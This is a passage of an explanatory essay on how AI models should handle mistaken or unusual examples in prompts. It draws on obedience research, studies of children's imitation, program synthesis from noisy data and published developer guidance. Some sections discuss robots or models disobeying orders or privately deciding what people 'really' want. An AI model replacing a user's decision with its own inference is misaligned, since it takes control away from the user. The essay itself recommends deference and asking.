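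These results depend on the robot's model of what the person might care about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

Limiting an assistant to a few sensible rules protects it from strange conclusions, but it also leads the assistant to treat correct examples as mistakes when a missing feature keeps the real rule off the list. Suppose a coffee machine assumes that a customer's enjoyment rises or falls in a straight line with the size of the cup. Customers who like more coffee should then want a large, and those who like less should want a small. No customer with a preference should want a medium, so the machine will treat every order for one as a mistake.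 Similarly, an assistant that considers only the type of transport can't represent the dinner rule, so thirty dinner taxis under meals will look like thirty slips.

Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is to choose the goal that makes the orders most probable, without favouring any goal beforehand. A robot that does this follows a person's first order whenever any robot that infers goals would follow it. Its actions also stay the same if it is wrong about how reliable the person is, provided the person's mistakes fit the noisy-rationality model. In the expense case, it would adopt the dinner rule after one dinner taxi, whether $\beta$ was 3 or 7. However, it would also treat the first example as intended if that example was a mistake.

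The other safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often some goal could explain an order taken alone. Even a mistaken order would usually be right under some goal, so orders that fit none suggest that the robot's list of goals is incomplete, and in that case it keeps obeying. In simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

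No real people took part in these tests, and the simulated person made only random errors of the kind the robot expected. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are poor. An example usually deserves a little less deference than an order, because an order requests a particular action now, while the worker who filed a taxi fare last week may not have thought about what the assistant would learn from it.

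### Working and teaching

How much an odd example reveals also depends on whether the person chose it as a lesson. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles of three other colours were either safe or deducted 2 points each, and participants earned two cents a point. In one condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch them and then act in a different grid. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk over safe tiles repeatedly. The repeated steps didn't help them reach the goal, but could show the learner which tiles were safe.

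A learner that knows it is watching a teacher can therefore infer more. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the learner is wrong about whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

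Suppose the robot initially thinks the two rules equally likely, and the person takes the pavement.

| What the robot assumes | Probability that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|
| The person is just walking | 67% |
| The person is teaching | 100% |

A robot that mistakes ordinary walking for teaching becomes certain of a rule that may not exist. If it instead mistakes teaching for ordinary walking, it still favours the right conclusion but is less confident than it could be.

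Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Suppose each robot responds as well as it can to the kind of person it assumes. Let $U_{tw}$ be the payoff when the person is teaching but the robot assumes they are working, with the first letter for what the person is doing and the second for what the robot assumes. Then

$$U_{tt} \ge U_{tw} \ge U_{ww} \ge U_{wt}$$

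The first inequality holds because a robot that assumes teaching does at least as well with a teacher as any other robot. The second holds because, when the robot assumes work, a teacher by definition does at least as well as a worker. The third holds because a robot that assumes work does at least as well with a worker as any other robot. Mistaking a worker for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a worker.

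They then tested both robots on the data from the grid experiment. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the robot that assumed playing did with teachers. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed playing was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

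Part of the reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70 percent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent, while the other robot was hardly affected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead at 90 percent. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' moves better did not improve its inferences, which fits the earlier finding that a learner can predict behaviour well and still get the goal wrong.

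The expense case shows a similar asymmetry. Suppose a worker going through the morning's pile has the earlier error rate of one in twenty, while a worker checking examples for a lesson has an error rate of one in a thousand. An odd dinner taxi then has an 83 percent chance of being an error if it comes from the pile and 9 percent if it comes from the lesson.

| Who the worker really is | What the assistant assumes | What it does | Expected cost |
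|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Asks | 2 |
| Working | Teaching | Copies | 8.3 |
| Teaching | Teaching | Copies | 0.9 |
| Teaching | Working | Asks | 2 |

Assuming that a demonstrator is teaching when they are just doing their work adds 6.3 to the loss, while the opposite mistake adds only 1.1. Some prompts make it clear which is happening, though. Three examples under the heading "follow this format" are meant to teach, but a folder of last year's claims probably isn't.

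### What children copy

Children face the same problem with adults, whose actions they often don't understand. The toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment completed acts that an adult had tried and failed to perform. Alanqary and colleagues cite evidence that 18-month-olds allow for people's errors when working out what those people want, and can then help them.

*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) reported that infants also consider why an adult does something odd. In the study, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. Later, 69 percent of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21 percent if the adult had been holding a blanket around their shoulders. The infants seemed to reason that an adult with free hands must have had a purpose in using the head, whereas the adult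 holding the blanket had no choice.

Later researchers proposed simpler explanations. Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that infants have to lean on their hands to touch a lamp with their heads. They could match this movement to that of the adult whose free hands rested on the table, but not to that of the adult in the blanket. Beisert and colleagues (2012) argued that the blanket distracted the infants. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were, they got the opposite of the results that rational imitation predicts. It is therefore uncertain whether infants of this age weigh an adult's reasons at all, but it would still be sensible for a learner to follow the policy that Gergely and colleagues described and give less weight to an odd choice that circumstances forced on the demonstrator.

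Older children copy much more than they need to. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three to four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the steps, such as poking a stick into a hole in the top, did nothing. Both species copied these steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and the steps were obviously useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children still copied them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children copied useless steps even after being told to leave out anything silly.

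Psychologists disagree about why children copy needless steps. Lyons and colleagues think that children assume a deliberate action must be part of how the object works. Others think that children are being sociable, or believe they are learning the proper way to do it. Whatever the reason, copying can be a good policy for someone who knows far less than the demonstrator. Suppose leaving out a necessary step is 50 times as bad as performing a needless one. By the formula above, the learner should skip a step only when more than 98 percent sure that it is useless, and someone following a recipe or a laboratory protocol for the first time is rarely that sure.

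The argument for copying an unexplained step is strongest when the demonstrator is competent and acted deliberately, the step takes little effort, and the learner can't tell what it is for. The argument is weaker for a language model than for a child, because the model may have more information about the subject than the person who wrote the example. But it still has less information about that person's company, readers and reasons.

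### Oddities that people want to keep

An assistant's finished work often becomes the example for the next piece of work, so a small tendency to copy or correct can have large effects. Suppose each batch of claims serves as the examples for the next. If the assistant always copies, a wrong category will remain until someone outside the process notices it. If it replaces half of the unusual categories in every batch with the usual ones, five batches will remove about 97 percent of the mistakes, along with the same share of the intended exceptions unless the assistant can tell the two apart.

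A model that corrects too readily is also hard to steer by example. People often give examples to show a model something it wouldn't do by default. The instruction-tuned PaLM models that resisted flipped labels would have frustrated anyone who wanted those labels, and some large models corrected a typo when the task was to repeat a sentence exactly. Someone who can't change a model's behaviour with examples has to describe every preference in words, even those that are hard to describe.

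The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary from one oddity to another.

| What the examples contain | Cost of copying a mistake | Cost of removing something intended | Correct only if a mistake is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with no capital letters | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Sarcastic praise labelled "positive" | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Old functions that return −1 when they fail | 3 | 40 | 93% |
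| Database queries that let an attacker run commands | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Someone who supplies three poems with no capitals and odd line breaks, and asks for another in the same style, wants the new poem to have no capitals either, and probably wants the odd line breaks too. The way the examples are written is part of the goal, so there is no better version for the model to aim at. The model still has to decide which features belong to the style. A misspelling is probably deliberate if it appears in all three poems and a slip if it appears only once.

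Labelling rules are harder to judge. A researcher who labels "Great, another delay" as positive may have made a mistake, or may be studying the literal wording of reviews, in which case correcting the labels would damage the data. One such label among many ordinary ones could be either. If every sarcastic review has the same label, carelessness is unlikely, but the researcher may have misunderstood the labelling guide. The impossibility theorem implies that more labels from the same researcher can't settle this without some assumption about how the researcher makes mistakes. The model should follow the labels and mention the pattern, because a short note is quick to read and the researcher can check the guide.

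The old functions return −1 on failure, which looks wrong to a model trained mostly on newer code, where a failing function usually raises an error. But other parts of the program may check for −1, and a new function that behaves differently could break them. The model should therefore follow the old convention here, even if it was a poor choice twenty years ago and the model is confident that another method is better.

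The insecure queries may be just as consistent as the −1 convention. That consistency shows habit, but hardly anyone wants a program that attackers can control, so the habit is much more likely to be a mistake than a requirement. The model can follow the old code's naming and layout and still write the new query safely. Many examples mix features worth copying with features worth correcting, and a model that accepts or rejects the whole example will either repeat the mistakes or lose the useful features.

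### What developers ask of their models

The two developers that publish the most detailed guidance for their models both hold that literal obedience is not enough. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how it intends its models to behave. It explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

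According to passages from OpenAI's new Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model should consider how a user might respond to an overlooked consequence and bring it up where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made.

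For a slip, this principle fits the cost calculation fairly well. A worker who clicked "meals" by accident had already decided on travel, so correcting the receipt carries out that decision. But a worker who sincerely believes that taxis are meals chose that category on purpose. The assistant may be sure the worker would change their mind after reading the policy, but the worker hasn't done so yet. On this guidance, the assistant should point out the policy and wait for an answer, even if the calculation alone would favour correcting the receipt without asking.

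The update also has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz summarises the advice as to use this evidence, but not to overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. So one misfiled taxi in an old conversation would be weak grounds for ignoring a clear instruction today.

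The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more explicit about authority. It ranks instructions by their source and gives no authority to quoted text, tool outputs or the model's own earlier messages unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. It also excludes instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. Under these rules, pasted expense claims have no authority of their own. The instruction "File the rest like these" gives them some, but the assistant still need not repeat an apparent mistake. Mowshowitz considers the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

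Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which is used in training the company's Claude models, takes a similar middle position. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards. When Anthropic introduced the document, it said the document explains its reasons because models need to apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic accepted that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but said they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Examples have the same weakness when a model follows them too rigidly.

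These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI said its production models did not yet fully reflect the 2025 version of its document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A worker filing the taxi fare for a dinner under meals is a hard case, because a model could accept every principle in either document and still not know whether the worker made a mistake.

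## How should someone specify behaviour by example?

A model may be unable to tell whether the dinner taxi is a mistake, but the worker can clarify this in one sentence. A set of examples is a kind of specification, and its writer can make the intended behaviour easier to recover even if some examples are wrong. Researchers have formalised this problem in programming by example, where software writes a short program from pairs of inputs and outputs. For instance, a spreadsheet user types a few surnames next to a column of full names, and the software works out how to fill in the rest.

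### Errors, exceptions and the price of complexity

Most software that infers programs from examples accepts only programs that match every example, so one typo can lead to a bizarre program or none. In *Learning programs from noisy data*, Raychev, Bielik and colleagues (2016) let a program disagree with some of its examples. One component of their method generates a program from a small sample of the data, while avoiding programs that fit the sample too closely. Another uses that program's score on the full data to choose the next sample. One of their systems could detect wrong examples this way.

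Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, search for the program $p$ that minimises

$$L(p, D) + \lambda\, C(p)$$

The loss $L$ is the penalty for the program's disagreements with the examples $D$, $C$ is the program's complexity, such as its number of parts, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each part.

Suppose the rule "taxis go under travel" has three parts, and adding "except to client dinners, which go under meals" brings it to five. Each disagreement between a rule and an example carries a penalty of 1, and the examples include one taxi to a client dinner, filed under meals.

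| $\lambda$ | Score without the exception | Score with the exception | How the software treats the dinner taxi | Dinner taxis needed for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | As an exception | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 | As an error | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | As an error | 5 |

The lower score wins, so the software adopts the exception once the number of dinner taxis under meals is greater than $2\lambda$.

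The penalty for complexity need not be arbitrary. If both terms are negative log-probabilities, the program with the lowest total is the most probable one. Choosing between programs is then the same as the earlier comparison between a slip and the dinner rule. With the same figures, if the worker misfiles one receipt in twenty, a second dinner taxi filed under meals is enough to justify the exception.

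The penalty can't choose between exceptions of the same length. If the dinner was on a Tuesday, "except on Tuesdays" fits just as well.

Handa and Rinard also let the user list examples that the program must get right. If the worker lists the dinner taxi, the software has to reject "taxis go under travel" whatever the value of $\lambda$. But the listing doesn't show whether the exception is about dinners or Tuesdays, so giving a reason is more useful than only marking the example as deliberate.

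### Wrong answers that still contain information

A wrong output can be a good clue to what the user wants. If someone types "Smth" and "Jnes" next to two full names, neither answer is right, but the user obviously wants surnames. A loss that only counts how many outputs are wrong ignores this information.

Handa and Rinard tested three loss functions on 16 text tasks, such as extracting initials and reformatting names. Each task had four to seven examples, and the researchers deleted one character from some or all of the outputs.

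| What the loss measures | Correct examples needed |
|---|---|
| Missing characters, with at most one allowed per output | None on any task |
| Number of typing errors of any common kind | None on 8 tasks, 2 or 3 on the other 8 |
| Number of wrong outputs | 1 to 4 |

The software recovered a correct program on every task with the best-matched loss, even when every output was wrong. But the researchers had designed that loss for exactly the errors they introduced, and they counted a program as correct if it reproduced the original outputs, without testing it on new inputs. They expect more trouble when the wrong outputs all follow from a valid but incorrect program, and say the software would then need enough correct outputs to outweigh the wrong ones.

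### When more examples are enough

In a later paper, *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, Handa and Rinard (2021) prove that if two conditions hold, the probability that the software finds the right program approaches 1 as examples are added. They assume that the right program is among a finite set of candidates.

To single out the right program, the examples must eventually include inputs on which each rival program gives a different output from the right one. If every taxi receipt in the examples is for a client dinner, you can't tell whether all taxis go under meals or only dinner taxis do, however many examples you have.

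The other condition concerns the mistakes. Let $z_h$ be the right outputs, $y$ the outputs the person wrote, and $z$ any outputs that differ enough from the right ones. For any margin $\gamma$, enough examples must make it very likely that

$$L(z, y) - L(z_h, y) > \gamma$$

The right outputs must fit what the person wrote better than the wrong ones do, by enough to outweigh any initial preference for a wrong program. Demonstrations with occasional slips usually meet this condition, because each additional receipt tends to widen the gap. But if the worker puts every taxi under meals, the wrong rule fits perfectly and more receipts only make it look better.

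The paper also shows that the best loss for a given source of errors is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person would write $y$ if the right outputs were $z$. When the source is uncertain, the software should average that probability over the possible sources before taking the logarithm. A user can't calculate this for a language model, but can tell it what errors to expect, for example "I typed these quickly, so expect typos, but the categories are right."

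The proof assumes that the inputs don't depend on the rule. If each taxi receipt has an even chance of being for a dinner, it takes seven receipts before the chance that they are all for dinners falls below 1 percent. A person who knows the rule can rule this out by choosing two receipts, one for a dinner and one for another trip.

### Examples that fit several rules

People often leave out the example that would show which of two rules they mean. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) builds six tasks around this problem. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labelled Y. X could mean that the sentence is about a human or that it is set indoors. The two rules give different labels to "The researcher is in the meadow".

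People and models received two examples like these and an instruction that either named the category or left it blank. When the category was blank, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent. When the instruction named it, people made no errors on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did poorly, including some of similar size that had not been trained on human feedback.

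On one task, where the rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100 percent even with the category left blank. Apparently people noticed the negation at once and the models did not. A preference for one rule over others that fit the examples equally well is called an inductive bias, the subject of *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). Someone who shares the human bias could easily think two examples make the rule obvious.

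More examples also resolved the ambiguity. Over a series of 20 examples, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people, although every model did worse than an ideal learner. Training other models on ambiguous sets of examples greatly improved their performance on new ambiguous tasks, but training on unambiguous sets did not. These models are old, but no model can infer a distinction that its examples and instructions leave open.

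### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Altered but correct examples lowered accuracy in tests by Qiu and colleagues, but the tests also show when such examples help. In the main test, the researchers changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say…" and changed its label from positive to negative. Each prompt contained 32 examples, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random selections.

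The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ordinary test sentences and on sentences edited in the same way.

| Model | Test sentences | No examples | Ordinary examples | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| | Edited | 93.6 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| | Edited | 93.6 | 62.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
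| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Edited | 79.1 | 37.3 | 90.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-4-2B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| | Edited | 52.7 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| | Edited | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

Llama-2-7B did far worse on ordinary sentences with 32 correct but edited examples than with none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reverse the sentiment and did so even where no reversal was needed. The examples being unhelpful would explain only part of this drop, because the model still scored 85.6 percent when the example sentences were neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

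Conversely, ordinary examples cut accuracy on edited sentences from 93.6 to 48.0 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 79.1 to 37.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. Someone who tested only ordinary sentences would have missed this drop, because both models scored perfectly on them.

A mixture of ordinary and edited examples was usually a good compromise. Of the 15 models tested, 12 were more accurate on edited sentences when half the examples were edited than when all were ordinary. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by 5 points for Llama-2-7B and by less than 2.5 points for every other model.

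In the other tests, the edits added irrelevant information but left the answers unchanged. On the harder of two sets of maths problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5 to 28.2 percent when all 16 examples contained irrelevant numbers, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions lost no accuracy. On difficult logic problems, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5 to 67.6 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B only from 87.1 to 86.6.

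The order of the examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited examples were closest to the question, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first. A rule such as "put the best examples last" would therefore help one model and could harm another.

### Instructions that disagree with the examples

In the sentiment test, every example came with the instruction "You are doing sentiment analysis." This named the task but didn't specify how to treat "can't", and the small models still went wrong. The instructions that worked for Tamkin and colleagues named the feature that separated the competing rules. A useful instruction for the assistant would therefore be "taxis go under travel unless they are to a client dinner", rather than "file these expense claims".

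Flawed or contradictory examples can affect behaviour even when the instruction is clear, as they did with Llama 3.1 8B, Codex and Any2Act's robot.

A small model may fail to follow an instruction even when no examples contradict it. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, which usually gave the true sentiment when told to give the opposite, had the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked it for wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, it still chose the right answer 71 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 0.5 to 4 percent of the time.

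Larger models can weigh instructions and examples sensibly when told how reliable each is. In the test that combined descriptions with examples, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 relied less on the description when told it might be wrong. A prompt should therefore state whether the instructions or the examples take priority. This advice also fits OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which gives pasted material no authority unless an instruction grants it some.

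### Writing the prompt

The worker should look for repeated errors first, because they do more damage than scattered ones and more examples won't correct them. Checking one example of each kind finds them more reliably than checking at random. Suppose there are 40 receipts, four of each of ten kinds, and all four taxi receipts are misfiled. Ten receipts chosen at random will include no taxi receipt 30 percent of the time, while one of each kind always includes one. The worker should compare how each selected receipt was filed with the written policy, or ask a colleague.

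If the worker knows the right category for a misfiled receipt, correcting it is the simplest option. If not, leaving the receipt out is better, because in Bodner's tests a missing example did less harm than a wrong one. An error is worth keeping only if it shows the model something to avoid, and it should then appear next to its correction, because marking a draft as wrong didn't reliably help.

The remaining examples should cover the kinds of receipt the assistant will have to file, including the awkward ones. They should also separate features that happen to occur together, for example by including a dinner taxi on a Thursday and an airport taxi on a Tuesday. Qiu and colleagues' results are a reason not to fill the prompt with rare cases, at least for a small model.

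The worker could then write something like this above the examples:

> File each receipt by the purpose of the spending, following the company's policy. Taxis go under travel. Receipt 6 is a deliberate exception because a taxi to a client dinner counts as part of the dinner. I filed the others quickly, so there may be mistakes. If an example conflicts with these rules, follow the rules and tell me which example it was.

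The first two sentences state the goal and the main rule, so the model has less to infer from the examples. The third rules out the theory about Tuesdays by giving the reason for the exception. The fourth describes how reliable the examples are, and the last covers what to do about a conflict. No experiment has tested this exact combination, so the advice is an inference from separate tests, most of them on simpler tasks.

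### Testing the rule

To test the model, the worker should list the rules it could plausibly have learned and choose new receipts on which those rules give different results. Receipts that resemble the examples are a weak test, because a model that has learned the wrong rule may still file them correctly.

| Rule the model may have learned | Taxi to the airport | Taxi to a client dinner | Train to a client dinner |
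|---|---|---|---|
| All taxis under travel | Travel | Travel | Travel |
| Taxis to client dinners under meals | Travel | Meals | Travel |
| All transport to client dinners under meals | Travel | Meals | Meals |
| All taxis under meals | Meals | Meals | Travel |

Each row is different, so these three receipts can tell the four rules apart if the model applies one of them consistently. With these receipts, the worker also has to decide where a train to a client dinner belongs, which the prompt above doesn't settle. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so several receipts of each kind are worth trying.

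The worker should also run the same test with the instructions alone, because even correct examples can make a model perform worse. If the assistant files the receipts just as well without the eight claims, the worker can leave the claims out, which also removes any mistakes they contain.
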